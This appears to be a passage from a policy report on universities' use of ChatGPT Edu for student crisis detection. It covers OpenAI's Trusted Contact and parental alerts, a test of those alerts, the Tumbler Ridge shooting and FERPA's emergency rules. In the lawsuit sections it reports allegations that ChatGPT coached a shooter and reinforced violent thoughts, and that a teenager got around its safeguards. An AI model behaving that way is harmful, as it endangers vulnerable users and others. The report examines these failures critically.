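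An alarm, by contrast, has to respond differently to a student in danger than to everyone else. The classifier in the earlier campus example flagged 90% of the students in danger and 1% of everyone else, so a student in danger was 90 times as likely to be flagged. Allowing that difference would require an ε of at least 4.5, the natural logarithm of 90. With an ε of 0.5, a δ of zero and the same 1% of false alarms, the system could flag at most 1.65% of the students in danger. A classifier that was better at telling these students from everyone else would exceed the limit by even more.

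A minimum group size has the same effect, because one student is too few to meet it. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding rare but very consequential behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. That would include a student planning to attack someone, and an aggregate report would not warn the intended victim.

A vendor could run an individual classifier alongside the aggregate report, but the differential privacy guarantee would not cover the classifier's flags. A university should be suspicious of any vendor that offers alerts about individual students and describes them as differentially private.

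### Using such a report

The counselling service could still make good use of the table. It could open later in the weeks before exams, move appointments from quieter months, or ask departments to spread out their deadlines. It could also compare the figures with its own waiting list, a sensible check because little is known about how well these tools judge emotions. If the report shows 600 students in distress but bookings have barely risen, students may not know about the service or may not want to use it.

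The report might be most valuable as a check on the assistant. It could show how many students wrote about suicide without the assistant suggesting human help. If that number reached the minimum of 50, the university could ask the vendor for a fix without opening any conversations. A problem that affected 30 students in a week would stay hidden unless the university combined enough weeks to reach 50.

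A university should decide in advance what it will do if it learns that about 60 students are planning suicide and it can't identify them. Staff will want to lower the minimum group size or trace the results, but either would break the promise students relied on when they wrote. The university could instead send every student the same message about where to get help, which would reach the 60 without identifying them.

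Anthropic's studies with outside researchers left out Team, Enterprise and API accounts, so they don't describe how people use Claude through an institution's workspace. Anthropic also runs the analyses. A university that wants a report on its own students would need its vendor to run one on the campus workspace. The contract should specify the categories, the minimum number of students, the value of ε and whether anyone can trace the results. The university could also download the messages through a service such as OpenAI's Compliance Platform and analyse them, but it would then have a copy of every conversation it had promised not to read.

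## From a flag to a person who acts

An institution can't use an aggregate report to send someone to a student's door that night. That requires *escalation*, which means passing a concern to someone who can act on it. A company can detect danger accurately without escalating it. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and employees read her conversations. OpenAI closed her account but told nobody outside the company, and eight months later she killed eight people.

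A flag can do some good without leaving the vendor, for example by making the assistant show a crisis number, but then the user has to be the one who acts.

### What the designers have to decide

Suppose a classifier flags the Chico State student's message, "I don't think I can keep doing this," at two in the morning. What happens next depends on decisions somebody made long before.

The designers need a threshold for passing on a concern. It can be stricter than the classifier's threshold for a flag, since most flags can be wrong. They also need a reviewer, which could be software or a person. Software can decide within seconds, while a person is probably better at telling despair from a bad week but has to read the conversation.

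Who receives the flag may matter most. A roommate can knock on the door but may not know what to say, while a counsellor will know, but the office may be closed. A relative may be the reason the student is in despair. Police can force the door, and in North America they will be armed.

The remaining decisions are how much the alert reveals, how quickly it goes out, and whether the user learns about it. Telling the student gives her a chance to explain or to call someone herself, but a user who is planning an attack may only learn to be more careful.

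These decisions depend on one another. If an alert contains no quotations, the recipient can't check it and has to trust the reviewer. If it has to arrive within five minutes, the reviewer can't read much. Since a mistaken alert to a sister may lead to nothing worse than an awkward phone call, the threshold for telling her can be much lower than for calling the police.

### How Trusted Contact works

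OpenAI began to release Trusted Contact, a scheme for adults, on 7 May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a user starts by naming one adult, such as a friend or relative, in ChatGPT's settings. That person receives an invitation describing the role and has a week to accept it. If they decline or don't answer, the user can choose somebody else. Either the user or the contact can end the arrangement later.

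From then on, OpenAI's software looks for conversations in which the user seems to be talking about suicide in a way that suggests serious danger. When it finds one, the user sees a notice that OpenAI may alert the contact. ChatGPT also encourages her to contact that person herself and suggests ways to begin. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the company sends the conversation for human review or alerts the contact only after the user has received this notice.

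A small team of specially trained people then reviews the situation. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text or WhatsApp, or in ChatGPT. The sample message says that the user "discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern" and asks the contact to reach out. It includes no quotations or transcripts, warns that the system may have misread the conversation, and links to advice on how to talk to someone in distress.

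OpenAI tries to complete the review in under an hour, but that target doesn't include the time a contact takes to see the alert. If the Chico student named her sister as her contact and wrote at two in the morning, a reviewer might finish by three, but the sister might not look at her phone until seven. OpenAI warns users that a contact may not be available and that the feature is not an emergency service.

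The scheme handles privacy better than the bare safety signals that vendors have built for businesses. A person has checked the flag, so the student's sister can take a short message seriously without seeing what the student wrote. The student also chose the recipient in advance, when she was presumably calmer, and she learns of a possible alert before anybody sends it. But users can remove their contact at any time, so a student who regretted the arrangement might be able to cancel it while the reviewer was still reading.

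The feature also helps only people who have someone to name and who set it up before they need it. A student whose partner is abusing her might well have named that partner as her contact. The feature does nothing for the potential victims of a violent user, because OpenAI designed it to address suicide risk.

Arthur Evans, chief executive of the American Psychological Association, endorsed the idea in OpenAI's announcement, saying that social connection protects people in distress. That supports the value of having friends, but it doesn't show that an alert from a software company gets a friend to the person in time. The announcement contains no trial results.

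### Why campus accounts don't have it

OpenAI offers Trusted Contact only on personal accounts, not in shared workspaces such as ChatGPT Business, Enterprise or Edu. OpenAI has made small changes since the launch, adding WhatsApp as a way to send alerts, but it still excluded shared workspaces in August 2026.

So none of the roughly 250,000 people who have activated accounts at California State University (CSU) can use the feature on those accounts. If the Chico student had named her sister on her personal account and then wrote about suicide from her campus account, her sister would not get an alert. The two versions of ChatGPT look much alike, so a student could easily assume that a safety feature she turned on in one also works in the other.

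A student might therefore have more protection on a free account than on the one her university pays for. University staff have promised not to read what she writes on the campus account, and OpenAI's terms for Edu don't list a student in danger as a reason for human review. San Diego State invites people with free accounts to move their existing chats into the campus workspace, where no trusted contact would be alerted to later messages.

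OpenAI gives no reason for the exclusion. A plausible reason is the restrictions on human review, since every alert requires a reviewer to assess a conversation. An employer might also object to a vendor contacting an employee's husband about something she wrote on a work account.

Students can keep a personal account for personal matters, but they give up some privacy. The court order that made OpenAI preserve deleted chats in 2025, for example, covered personal accounts but not Edu ones. Students choosing between the two accounts need to know what each one lacks, and a university could tell them in one sentence that Trusted Contact does not work on the campus account.

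### The Raine lawsuit

OpenAI built alerts for parents after Adam Raine's death, and later built them for adults' friends. Adam was 16 and had talked to ChatGPT for months. His parents sued in August 2025. Their lawyers at Edelson PC write in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged his messages repeatedly, and that "no meaningful intervention followed".

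In the complaint, the family says the system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. If those figures are right, the choice of threshold hardly mattered, because even a 90% threshold would have produced 23 warnings, and the system had no one to send them to. eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* reported that Maria Raine complained in an NBC News interview that the chatbot had known about her son's plan and had done nothing.

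OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the court in November 2025. It argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had got around its safeguards, and that its terms required someone his age to have a parent's consent. Both sides' accounts are claims, not court findings, but they are consistent with ChatGPT having detected signs that Adam needed help. The messages urging him to seek it all went to Adam himself.

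By October 2026, OpenAI faced at least a dozen lawsuits over delusions, self-harm or suicide, according to Fowler's *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026).

### Alerts for parents

In September 2025, a month after the Raines sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls for users aged 13 to 17. Either the parent or the teenager can send an invitation to link their accounts. The teenager can unlink later, but the parent then receives a notice.

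The alerts work much like Trusted Contact. Software looks for signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews what it finds. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text and push notification, unless they have opted out. Parents cannot read the chats through these controls, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

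In July 2026, OpenAI also began alerting parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity, according to an update on *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar*, the Swedish version of its parental controls page. It does not intend these alerts to cover fiction, gaming or general anger. In August it added alerts about eating disorders as part of its ChatGPT for Teens settings package.

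Most university students are too old for these alerts, which matter more to schools and to the parents of younger teenagers. But a test of the alerts provides the best public evidence on whether such a scheme delivers its warnings.

### A test of the parental alerts

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested how bad a conversation must get before ChatGPT warns a parent. Klein (2026) reported the test in *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes*, written for Education Week on 7 October 2026.

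For the main experiment in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers created more than a dozen free accounts and linked each one to a parent's account. They played four invented teenagers: a 14-year-old who wanted to end her life, a 13-year-old who was injuring herself, and a 16-year-old and a 17-year-old with eating disorders. Each conversation had a set length, ranging from under five minutes to an hour, and the testers described the danger explicitly from the first few exchanges. The institute's separate, longer tests of ChatGPT's replies also happened to produce some alerts.

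| Accounts | Testing | Alerts received | Time to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen new accounts | One conversation each, up to an hour | None | None arrived |
| One account for a 13-year-old, before ChatGPT for Teens | 990 prompts over several weeks | Two | Three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure |
| Another account for a 13-year-old, after the launch | 450 prompts over several weeks | Two | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

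The alerts that did arrive were hard to use. No alert sent after the launch included the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell whether the danger was current. OpenAI also didn't repeat the alerts, even though the testers kept writing about the same subjects.

OpenAI replied that most of the tests "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete", according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The company told the institute that alerts start working about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts, and added this to its help pages. The institute then checked its records and found that some of the accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer.

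The objection therefore explains only some of the missing alerts, since the accounts linked for longer produced none either. The institute doesn't say how many accounts were in each group, so it is hard to judge how much evidence is left. The delay is also a weakness in itself, because a parent who links the accounts on the evening they become worried will get no alerts for about three hours. OpenAI had not told parents about this delay before the test.

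The institute concluded that alerts depend on weeks of worrying conversations and not on how serious any one message is. That is possible, but two accounts are weak evidence for it. The accounts that produced alerts were also paid, while the new accounts were free. OpenAI is unlikely to send alerts only to paying customers, but the test can't rule it out.

Four alerts from 1,440 prompts is also not a failure rate. Child psychiatrists had judged beforehand that 792 of those prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline, but contacting a parent requires stronger grounds than offering a hotline. The institute also looked only for missed alerts, so a system that alerted parents every time a teenager mentioned sadness would have passed the main experiment easily, even though families would soon have stopped reading the alerts.

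When the institute tested mental health apps designed for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. The companies behind those apps have far fewer users and expect such conversations, so they can arrange a call more easily. But the tests at least show that a much faster response is feasible.

When an alert fails, the teenager has only ChatGPT's reply. Fowler, who works with the institute, reports that replies to prompts that called for a crisis resource named a hotline 33% of the time before the launch and 23% afterwards. Replies more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new settings didn't necessarily cause the drop.

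Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it tests. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) states that the institute alone controls its findings, and the verdict of "unacceptable risk" gives little reason to think OpenAI influenced them. In August, the institute's *what we still need to know about the new chatgpt for teens* had listed basic facts that OpenAI had not made public, including how many families had linked accounts and how often the system failed to send an alert. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing these facts.

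### Tumbler Ridge

In the Tumbler Ridge case, the warning reached people who could have passed it on, and they disagreed about whether to do so.

In June 2025, systems that scan ChatGPT for misuse, including furthering violence, flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed her conversations, which described scenarios involving gun violence. Some of them saw "an imminent risk of serious harm to others" and recommended contacting the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided the case did not meet their standard. OpenAI banned the account and kept the conversations but told no one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), which drew on earlier Wall Street Journal reporting.

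Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after the shooting, once police had released her name.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed an education assistant and five students aged 12 and 13, and then herself. Another 27 people were injured. One of them, 12-year-old Maya Gebala, was shot three times while shielding her classmates and has a permanent brain injury.

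In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained why the company had not reported an account to the police in June 2025. She wrote that OpenAI had not found "credible and imminent planning", which its rules then required for a report. Under the changed rules, a case may qualify even if the user does not discuss "the target, means, and timing of planned violence", if there may be a risk of imminent violence. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same account if it discovered it today.

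The old rule set a high bar for a chat log, because people planning violence have little reason to tell a chatbot the date. The attack came eight months after the ban, so OpenAI's leaders may have been right in June that nothing was imminent. Their mistake was having no response between closing an account and calling the police, such as reviewing the case a month later. The new rule is looser about what a user must write but still refers to imminent violence, so it could still fail to cover a slow build-up.

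O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months" before her letter, so OpenAI probably began to loosen its rules before the shooting. It still had Van Rootselaar's conversations, and if it had reviewed the accounts it had banned under the old rule, it might have reported hers in time. The letter does not mention such a review.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April. "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement," he wrote (quoted in Michigan Public, 2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

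As The Next Web pointed out, nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the shooting, because OpenAI never made one. The police might have visited and found nothing they could act on. But a ban alone was very weak protection, since Van Rootselaar could get around it with a new account.

### What Canada has done since

In April 2026, Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats they found. The federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June. Its provisions on chatbots include duties to intervene in a crisis and a new regulator with strong investigative powers, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Global News reported that the companies would need protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded a Canadian AI safety group, told the outlet that the bill's effect would depend on the details.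 For a case like Tumbler Ridge, the most important detail is whether a protocol must ever include a call to the police or can end with a helpline number.

Most of the other activity has been in the courts. Seven families sued in federal court in California, and 30 more people, including students and staff who were at the school, announced similar suits in September, according to Chiang's *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026). Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

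British Columbia itself sued OpenAI in California on 21 September. It argued that "one telephone call to the RCMP", the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, "could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Days later, its attorney general said she had asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*).

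By then, media reports had suggested that ChatGPT coached the shooter. Prime Minister Mark Carney responded that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant the existing bill or a new one (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). If the reports are right, the case involves a failure by the assistant as well as a failure to escalate. The families also allege that OpenAI built the model, GPT-4o, to reinforce violent thoughts instead of challenging them.

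British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating and has ordered OpenAI to hand over documents. OpenAI has asked a court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Until the documents or the evidence in the lawsuits become public, outsiders can't tell whether the employees or their leaders interpreted the conversations more accurately.

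In *british columbia is suing openai*, a lawyer who writes as kylaleelawyer argues that the province has chosen the wrong remedy. She argues that a lawsuit may take years and rests on an untested duty of care, while the province could, in a single session, pass a law that requires the call. Such a law would be quicker and clearer, but a company that faces a penalty for every missed threat and none for a mistaken report will report far too much unless the law defines the threshold carefully.

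### When to call the police

The case for calling the police is strongest when the user threatens someone else, because a user who is planning an attack is unlikely to have arranged for a friend to be alerted. Police can visit, check whether the person has weapons, and compare the report with what they already know. An officer who has been to the user's house twice may learn more from six alarming messages than a vendor like OpenAI, which sees only the chat.

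The case is weaker for suicide. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. Altman wrote the next month that for users under 18, the company would try to reach the parents first and contact the authorities only if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent. Trying the parents first makes sense, because a police visit can itself be dangerous. In June 2020, an officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot and killed 26-year-old Chantel Moore during a wellness check.

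A false report can also kill. In December 2017, police in Wichita, Kansas, shot Andrew Finch dead at his front door after a stranger made a hoax call about a hostage-taking. A chatbot that passes threats to the police would give hoaxers another method. Someone who found a student's laptop unlocked could type a few threats to get armed officers sent to her room. Even without a hoax, the police could visit a student who was writing a thriller, and she might end up with a police record.

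How often such mistakes happen will depend partly on how many reports OpenAI makes, and O'Leary's letter gives no number. O'Leary promises "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement" but doesn't specify what OpenAI will publish. Lawyers for the families allege that OpenAI stayed silent about Van Rootselaar because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands", according to The Standard's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting*. OpenAI says it made no report because it saw no evidence of an imminent attack.

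The lawyers' figure is at least plausible. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. If one in a million of them wrote something each week that met the looser standard, OpenAI would make about 1,000 reports a week, or 52,000 a year, to police forces worldwide. Few of those users would go on to attack anyone, so a count of reports would be of limited use. Readers would also need to know how many reports led to a visit, how many the police considered well founded, and whether anyone was hurt.

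Large numbers are a reason for careful review, but they don't justify staying silent about a case that several trained reviewers considered dangerous. If employees who have read a conversation disagree about whether to call the police, the company could ask an outside expert, or briefly describe the concern to the police and let them decide whether to visit. Neither option would require reporting every user who writes about guns.

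A university's threat assessment team may be a better recipient than a distant police force for a report of a threat from a campus account. Many American universities have such a team, in which counsellors, deans and campus police consider a worrying student together. The team may already know the student, and it can start by talking to them instead of sending police. O'Leary promised the Canadian police a direct point of contact at OpenAI, but her letter doesn't mention universities or explain whether the new rules apply to Edu accounts. OpenAI's limits on human review of those accounts could stop a case before anyone had to decide whom to call.

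## When a university may open and share a conversation

A university that fears for a student must decide whether its staff may open her ChatGPT conversations and whether they may tell anyone else what they find. The main federal law here is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA), which university employees have sometimes taken as a reason to do neither. FERPA can allow both in an emergency. At San Diego State, for example, the university's own promise not to read conversations would be a bigger obstacle than FERPA.

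### What FERPA controls

FERPA applies to schools and universities that receive money from the US Department of Education, which includes nearly every American university. It has two main requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (2026). An institution must let people inspect their education records within 45 days of a request. It must also keep those records from everyone else unless it has written consent or an exception applies. These rights belong to parents until their child turns 18 or enters college, then pass to the student.

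Records about employees fall outside the law, with one exception that matters on a campus. If a student has a job because she is a student, her employment records count as education records, under the definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *What definitions apply to these regulations?*

The Supreme Court decided in 2002 that nobody can sue a university for breaking FERPA. Only the Department of Education can enforce the law, by investigating complaints and, as a last resort, cutting off federal money. Courts therefore interpret it mostly in disputes about something else, and they still disagree with the department about what an education record is.

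### Whether a chat log is an education record

An *education record*, whatever its format, must be directly related to a student and maintained by the institution or a party acting for it.

The conversations that matter most here easily meet the first condition. The log belongs to a named account, and a message in which a student describes her own suicidal thoughts is plainly about her. A request to fix a spreadsheet is less clearly about the student who sends it.

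The word "maintain" is harder to apply. OpenAI stores the chats under a contract with the university, in a workspace whose settings the university controls, so it appears to be a party acting for the institution. The U.S. Department of Education also reads the definition broadly. In 2025 it told schools that, apart from exceptions in the statute, all information directly related to a student would be part of her education records. In January 2026 it found California's education department out of compliance with FERPA because, it said, schools kept plans about pupils' gender identity in separate files to hide them from parents. That dispute was about something very different from chatbots, but it suggests that the department won't let a school avoid FERPA by choosing where to store a document.

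Courts have read "education records" more narrowly. In *Owasso v. Falvo* (2002), the Supreme Court held that papers pupils had graded for one another were not education records before the teacher recorded the grades, because the word "maintain" suggested files kept "in a records room at the school or on a permanent secure database".

A federal court in California applied this reasoning to email in 2009. A family wanted every email that mentioned their child, but the judge held that only emails in the permanent file counted as education records, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order on Summary Judgment of Student’s First Cause of Action*. The case arose under the federal special education law, which uses FERPA's definition of that term. The judge wrote that emails have "a fleeting nature", according to the Student Press Law Center's *Pennsylvania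 court ruling strengthens journalists' claim of access to emails* (2017), and a judge in Pennsylvania later relied on the decision.

Nevada's Supreme Court has reached a similar result. A trial court had ordered a school district to hand over all emails that mentioned one pupil, and the Supreme Court ruled that the lower court had defined education records too broadly, according to LCW's *Court limits scope of education records under FERPA and Nevada law*. The Supreme Court withdrew its first opinion in June 2025 and issued another in November, according to Thompson Coburn's *Are Student Emails “Maintained” under FERPA?* (2026).

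A chat log resembles those emails because the student can delete it and no member of staff has chosen to keep or file it. But the matter is not settled. As of October 2024, the department had issued no guidance on FERPA and chatbots, according to AACRAO's *Ask the FERPA Professors* (2024), a column from the association of American college registrars. The department has since planned to revise both the definition of education records and the rules on vendors, and Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education sets 2026 higher ed rule agenda* (2026) listed the proposal for September 2026.

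Judging by the court decisions, an unopened chat is probably not an education record, but it very likely becomes one when a dean's office saves a copy in a file about the student. A university would be wise to treat any chat as an education record as soon as it opens it. The emergency exception is broad enough that this would do little to limit sharing when a life is at risk.

### What a right to inspect would mean

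If chat logs were education records, students could demand to see them. A student can already scroll through her own chats, so the right would matter more for what she can't see, such as a copy that the university had downloaded or a classifier's label of "possible suicide risk". AACRAO's *Artificial Intelligence and FERPA*, the description of a training webinar, lists risk scores and chatbot logs among records that may count as education records. A student who found a wrong label could challenge it and ask for a hearing.

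A student who wants to inspect her chats would have to ask before the university deletes them. When someone leaves Chico State, the university permanently deletes their chats and offers no way to export them, according to its *ChatGPT Edu FAQ and Support Resources*. FERPA doesn't generally require universities to keep records, but it bars them from destroying a record while a request to inspect it is pending.

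FERPA's right to inspect records could also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Suppose a student writes to ChatGPT about a violent boyfriend who attends the same university. The log is arguably related to him too. FERPA would let him see only the parts about him, but she most needs to hide those. In a high school, the right belongs to the parents, so a father could ask to read what his 15-year-old had told the school's chatbot about him.

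These cases favour the courts' narrower definition, but that definition also has a drawback. If an unopened chat is not an education record, FERPA does not stop a university from opening or sharing it, and the student has to rely on state law and the confidentiality pledge.

### The vendor as a "school official"

A university doesn't need each student's consent to put education records on OpenAI's servers, because FERPA lets a contractor count as a "school official". The contractor must do work that the university would otherwise give its own employees, and the university must decide that the contractor has a legitimate educational interest in the records. The university must also have "direct control" over how the contractor keeps and uses the records, and the contractor may use them only for the purpose it received them for.

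A contract can be enough to establish direct control, and sometimes even a website's terms of service are. The U.S. Department of Education explained direct control in *Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (2008), where it published the present rules and answered 121 sets of public comments. Some commenters had asked about universities that were moving their email to Google or Microsoft. The department replied that the contract should forbid the company to use the records, or let anyone see them, except as the university required, and that the location of the servers was irrelevant.

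So whether ChatGPT Edu is "FERPA-compliant", as Chico State calls it, depends on the contract as much as on the software. Carnegie Mellon University (2025) lets people enter FERPA-protected data into ChatGPT Edu but bars health data protected by HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law. A student who describes her own depression doesn't break that rule, because HIPAA applies to clinics and insurers, not patients.

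The purpose limit fits poorly with OpenAI's right to run classifiers on campus chats to learn how people use its services. If the chats are education records, OpenAI would need to show that this analysis is part of its work for the university.

FERPA allows a university to authorise a vendor to share records on its behalf when an exception applies. A university could therefore use its contract to instruct OpenAI to call the campus duty officer if a reviewer believed a student's life was in danger. OpenAI would first have to include danger to a student among its reasons for human review of campus chats.

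### Records at the campus clinic

Under FERPA, notes about a college student are *treatment records*, not education records, if a counsellor or other health professional made or maintains them, uses them only for treatment and shares them only with others who provide it. The student has no FERPA right to inspect them, but she can have a doctor of her choice review them.

A conversation with ChatGPT doesn't qualify as a treatment record under FERPA, however much it resembles therapy, because no professional took part. If a counsellor copies part of it into her notes and uses them only to treat the student, that copy may qualify. Once she gives the copy to the dean for another purpose, the ordinary FERPA rules apply, including the emergency exception. Counsellors also have confidentiality duties under state law, so a university should ask them about those duties before it designs a procedure.

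### The emergency exception

In April 2007 a student at Virginia Tech shot and killed 32 people. Several university offices had known about his troubling behaviour, and a state review panel found that staff had wrongly believed privacy law stopped them from telling one another or his parents. FERPA already allowed universities to share student records in emergencies, but the regulations required them to interpret that exception strictly.

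The department removed that requirement in December 2008. Section 99.36 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) now lets a university consider "the totality of the circumstances". If it finds an "articulable and significant threat" to the health or safety of a student or another person, it may share education records with anyone who needs the information to protect that person.

A threat is "articulable" if an official can explain why she believes it exists, even if the student never spoke a threat aloud. "Significant" covers dangers such as substantial bodily harm. The emergency must be actual, impending or imminent, but the department accepts that it can build gradually, through warning signs that suggest a student may harm himself or others "at any moment".

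The Chico student's sentence, "I don't think I can keep doing this," would be weak evidence on its own, but much stronger if she had also given away her belongings and stopped answering her friends. A classifier's flag alone is also weak evidence, because it shows an official only that a program produced a high score. In the earlier campus example, about seven in eight flags were wrong. A flag might justify a friendly call from a counsellor, which reveals nothing to outsiders, but it would be a poor basis for calling the police.

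The U.S. Department of Education won't second-guess a university's decision to share information if it had a rational basis in what the university knew at the time, according to the department's *What does “articulable and significant threat” mean?* FERPA's emergency exception lasts only as long as the emergency and generally doesn't allow a blanket release, according to *When is it permissible to utilize FERPA’s health or safety emergency exception*, also from the department. Staff could tell the police about a student's messages from the night of an emergency, but they would struggle to justify handing over three years of chats.

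| Recipient | When FERPA lets a university share an education record |
|---|---|
| Counsellor, dean or threat assessment team | When they need it for their work, even without an emergency |
| Parents of a college student | In an emergency, or at any time if they claim the student as a tax dependent |
| Roommate, friend or previous school | In an emergency, if they could help or may know something useful |
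| Possible victim | In an emergency |
| City police | In an emergency, or under a subpoena or court order |
| A contact the student named | When the student's consent covers it, or in an emergency |

The university may share information with people who won't provide the protection themselves. For example, it may tell roommates something in order to learn more, and Clinton Community College's *Parent Resource FERPA* (2010) lists them among the possible recipients.

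The threat assessment team is useful in slower cases, such as when a student's writing about violence becomes more alarming over a semester, because its members can discuss the student before there is an emergency. A city police officer may sit on the team if the university controls how the officer uses the records, but the officer generally can't share what they learn with the police department until the team decides there is an emergency.

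During the 2008 consultation, critics objected that universities would use the looser rule as an excuse to share sensitive information, and that universities faced almost no liability because students couldn't sue. The department kept the looser rule but added a safeguard. A university must record what the threat was and whom it told, and keep that note for as long as it keeps the student's records. It can write the note after dealing with the emergency.

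This safeguard is fairly weak. A university must normally notify a student before it obeys a subpoena for her records, but FERPA doesn't require it to tell her about an emergency disclosure, so she would find the note only if she thought to ask for it.

### Permission without a duty

FERPA covers records, not everything that people at a university know. If a lecturer overhears a threat, or a residence adviser hears about one from a worried friend, FERPA doesn't stop them from telling the police or a parent.

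The emergency exception also doesn't require anyone to share anything. The department told commenters that it couldn't make a university contact a student's family even if the student had signed a consent form. A university that stays silent in an emergency has chosen to do so and can't fairly blame FERPA, though another law might require it to act.

Universities can make that choice easier by explaining it in advance. The University of Alaska's *FERPA and Campus Safety* says that the university may share records with police, medical staff and parents in an emergency. Students at a university with a confidentiality pledge need the same information next to the pledge, since few will look for it on a page about FERPA.

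### What the vendor may disclose, and the rules in Europe

The law separately allows OpenAI to disclose conversations in some cases. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's messages from revealing their contents. But a company may give messages to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires it to do so without delay. The police count as a government body, and a public university such as CSU arguably does too, but a private university's dean would not. A company can also share messages with anyone if the user consents.

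It is unsettled whether a conversation with a chatbot counts as a communication under a 1986 law. If it doesn't, the law wouldn't restrict OpenAI, and the company's contract with the university would matter more. OpenAI's staff may open campus chats to meet legal requirements, but the law only permits disclosure, so it probably doesn't give them grounds to open a chat.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers opening a chat as well as sharing it. An institution may use personal data when necessary to protect someone's "vital interests", which usually means their life. For health data, which would include a message about suicidal thoughts, the institution can rely on vital interests only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent. Staff can usually ask for consent from a student who is still answering her phone, so a European university would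 often need another legal ground, such as a national law on protecting people at risk. If she has lost consciousness, the vital-interests ground fits much better.

### A procedure for opening a conversation

HIPAA's security rules require hospitals to have a procedure for getting confidential electronic records in an emergency. Many use a control called "break the glass", after the cover on a fire alarm. A doctor who doesn't normally have access to a patient's chart can open it at once by entering a reason. The system logs her name, and a privacy officer may later ask her to justify opening it.

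A university could log each time someone opens a conversation and review it later, as hospitals do with patient records, but it should be slower to open one. Patients expect hospital staff to read their charts, and an unconscious patient may die if nobody checks her allergies. Students have been promised that nobody will read their chats, and staff can often help a student without reading any. Few people at a university would ever need to open a conversation, so it can require approval first.

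Some campuses already have parts of such a procedure. Duke requires two approvals, though the approvers may be hard to reach at night, and Boulder has an emergency exception. Carnegie Mellon reserves a right to monitor use of ChatGPT Edu "to ensure compliance", which has little to do with a student in danger.

A full procedure would start with a short list of conditions for opening a conversation. Staff could do so only if a named person had reported a specific danger to someone's life, or if a student was missing and there was reason to fear for her safety. A lecturer's suspicion about an essay would never qualify.

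Two people from different offices, such as the dean and the counsellor on call that night, would then have to agree. They need a way to test their judgement under pressure, and could use the four factors in a federal rule on releasing records in an emergency. The rule, which has been in the Code of Federal Regulations since 1978 and covers schools run by the Bureau of Indian Affairs, lists the seriousness of the threat, the need for the records, whether the recipients can deal with the emergency, and how urgent it is. The need for the records deserves the most attention on a campus, because knocking on the student's door will often make reading the chat unnecessary.

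If both approvers agree, an IT employee would retrieve only the relevant account's messages from perhaps the last two days and send them to the counsellor. Neither the dean nor the campus police would need the transcript. The university has to arrange beforehand for someone on call to have permission to download messages. If the second approver doesn't answer within ten minutes, the first could go ahead alone and explain the decision to a review panel the next day.

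The log should record who asked, who approved, which messages the counsellor read and whom the university told. FERPA's note covers only disclosures. The university should also tell the student within a few days that staff read her messages, preferably in person, unless this would put her or someone else in danger. If the university published how often staff used the procedure each year, students could judge whether emergencies were as rare as it had promised.

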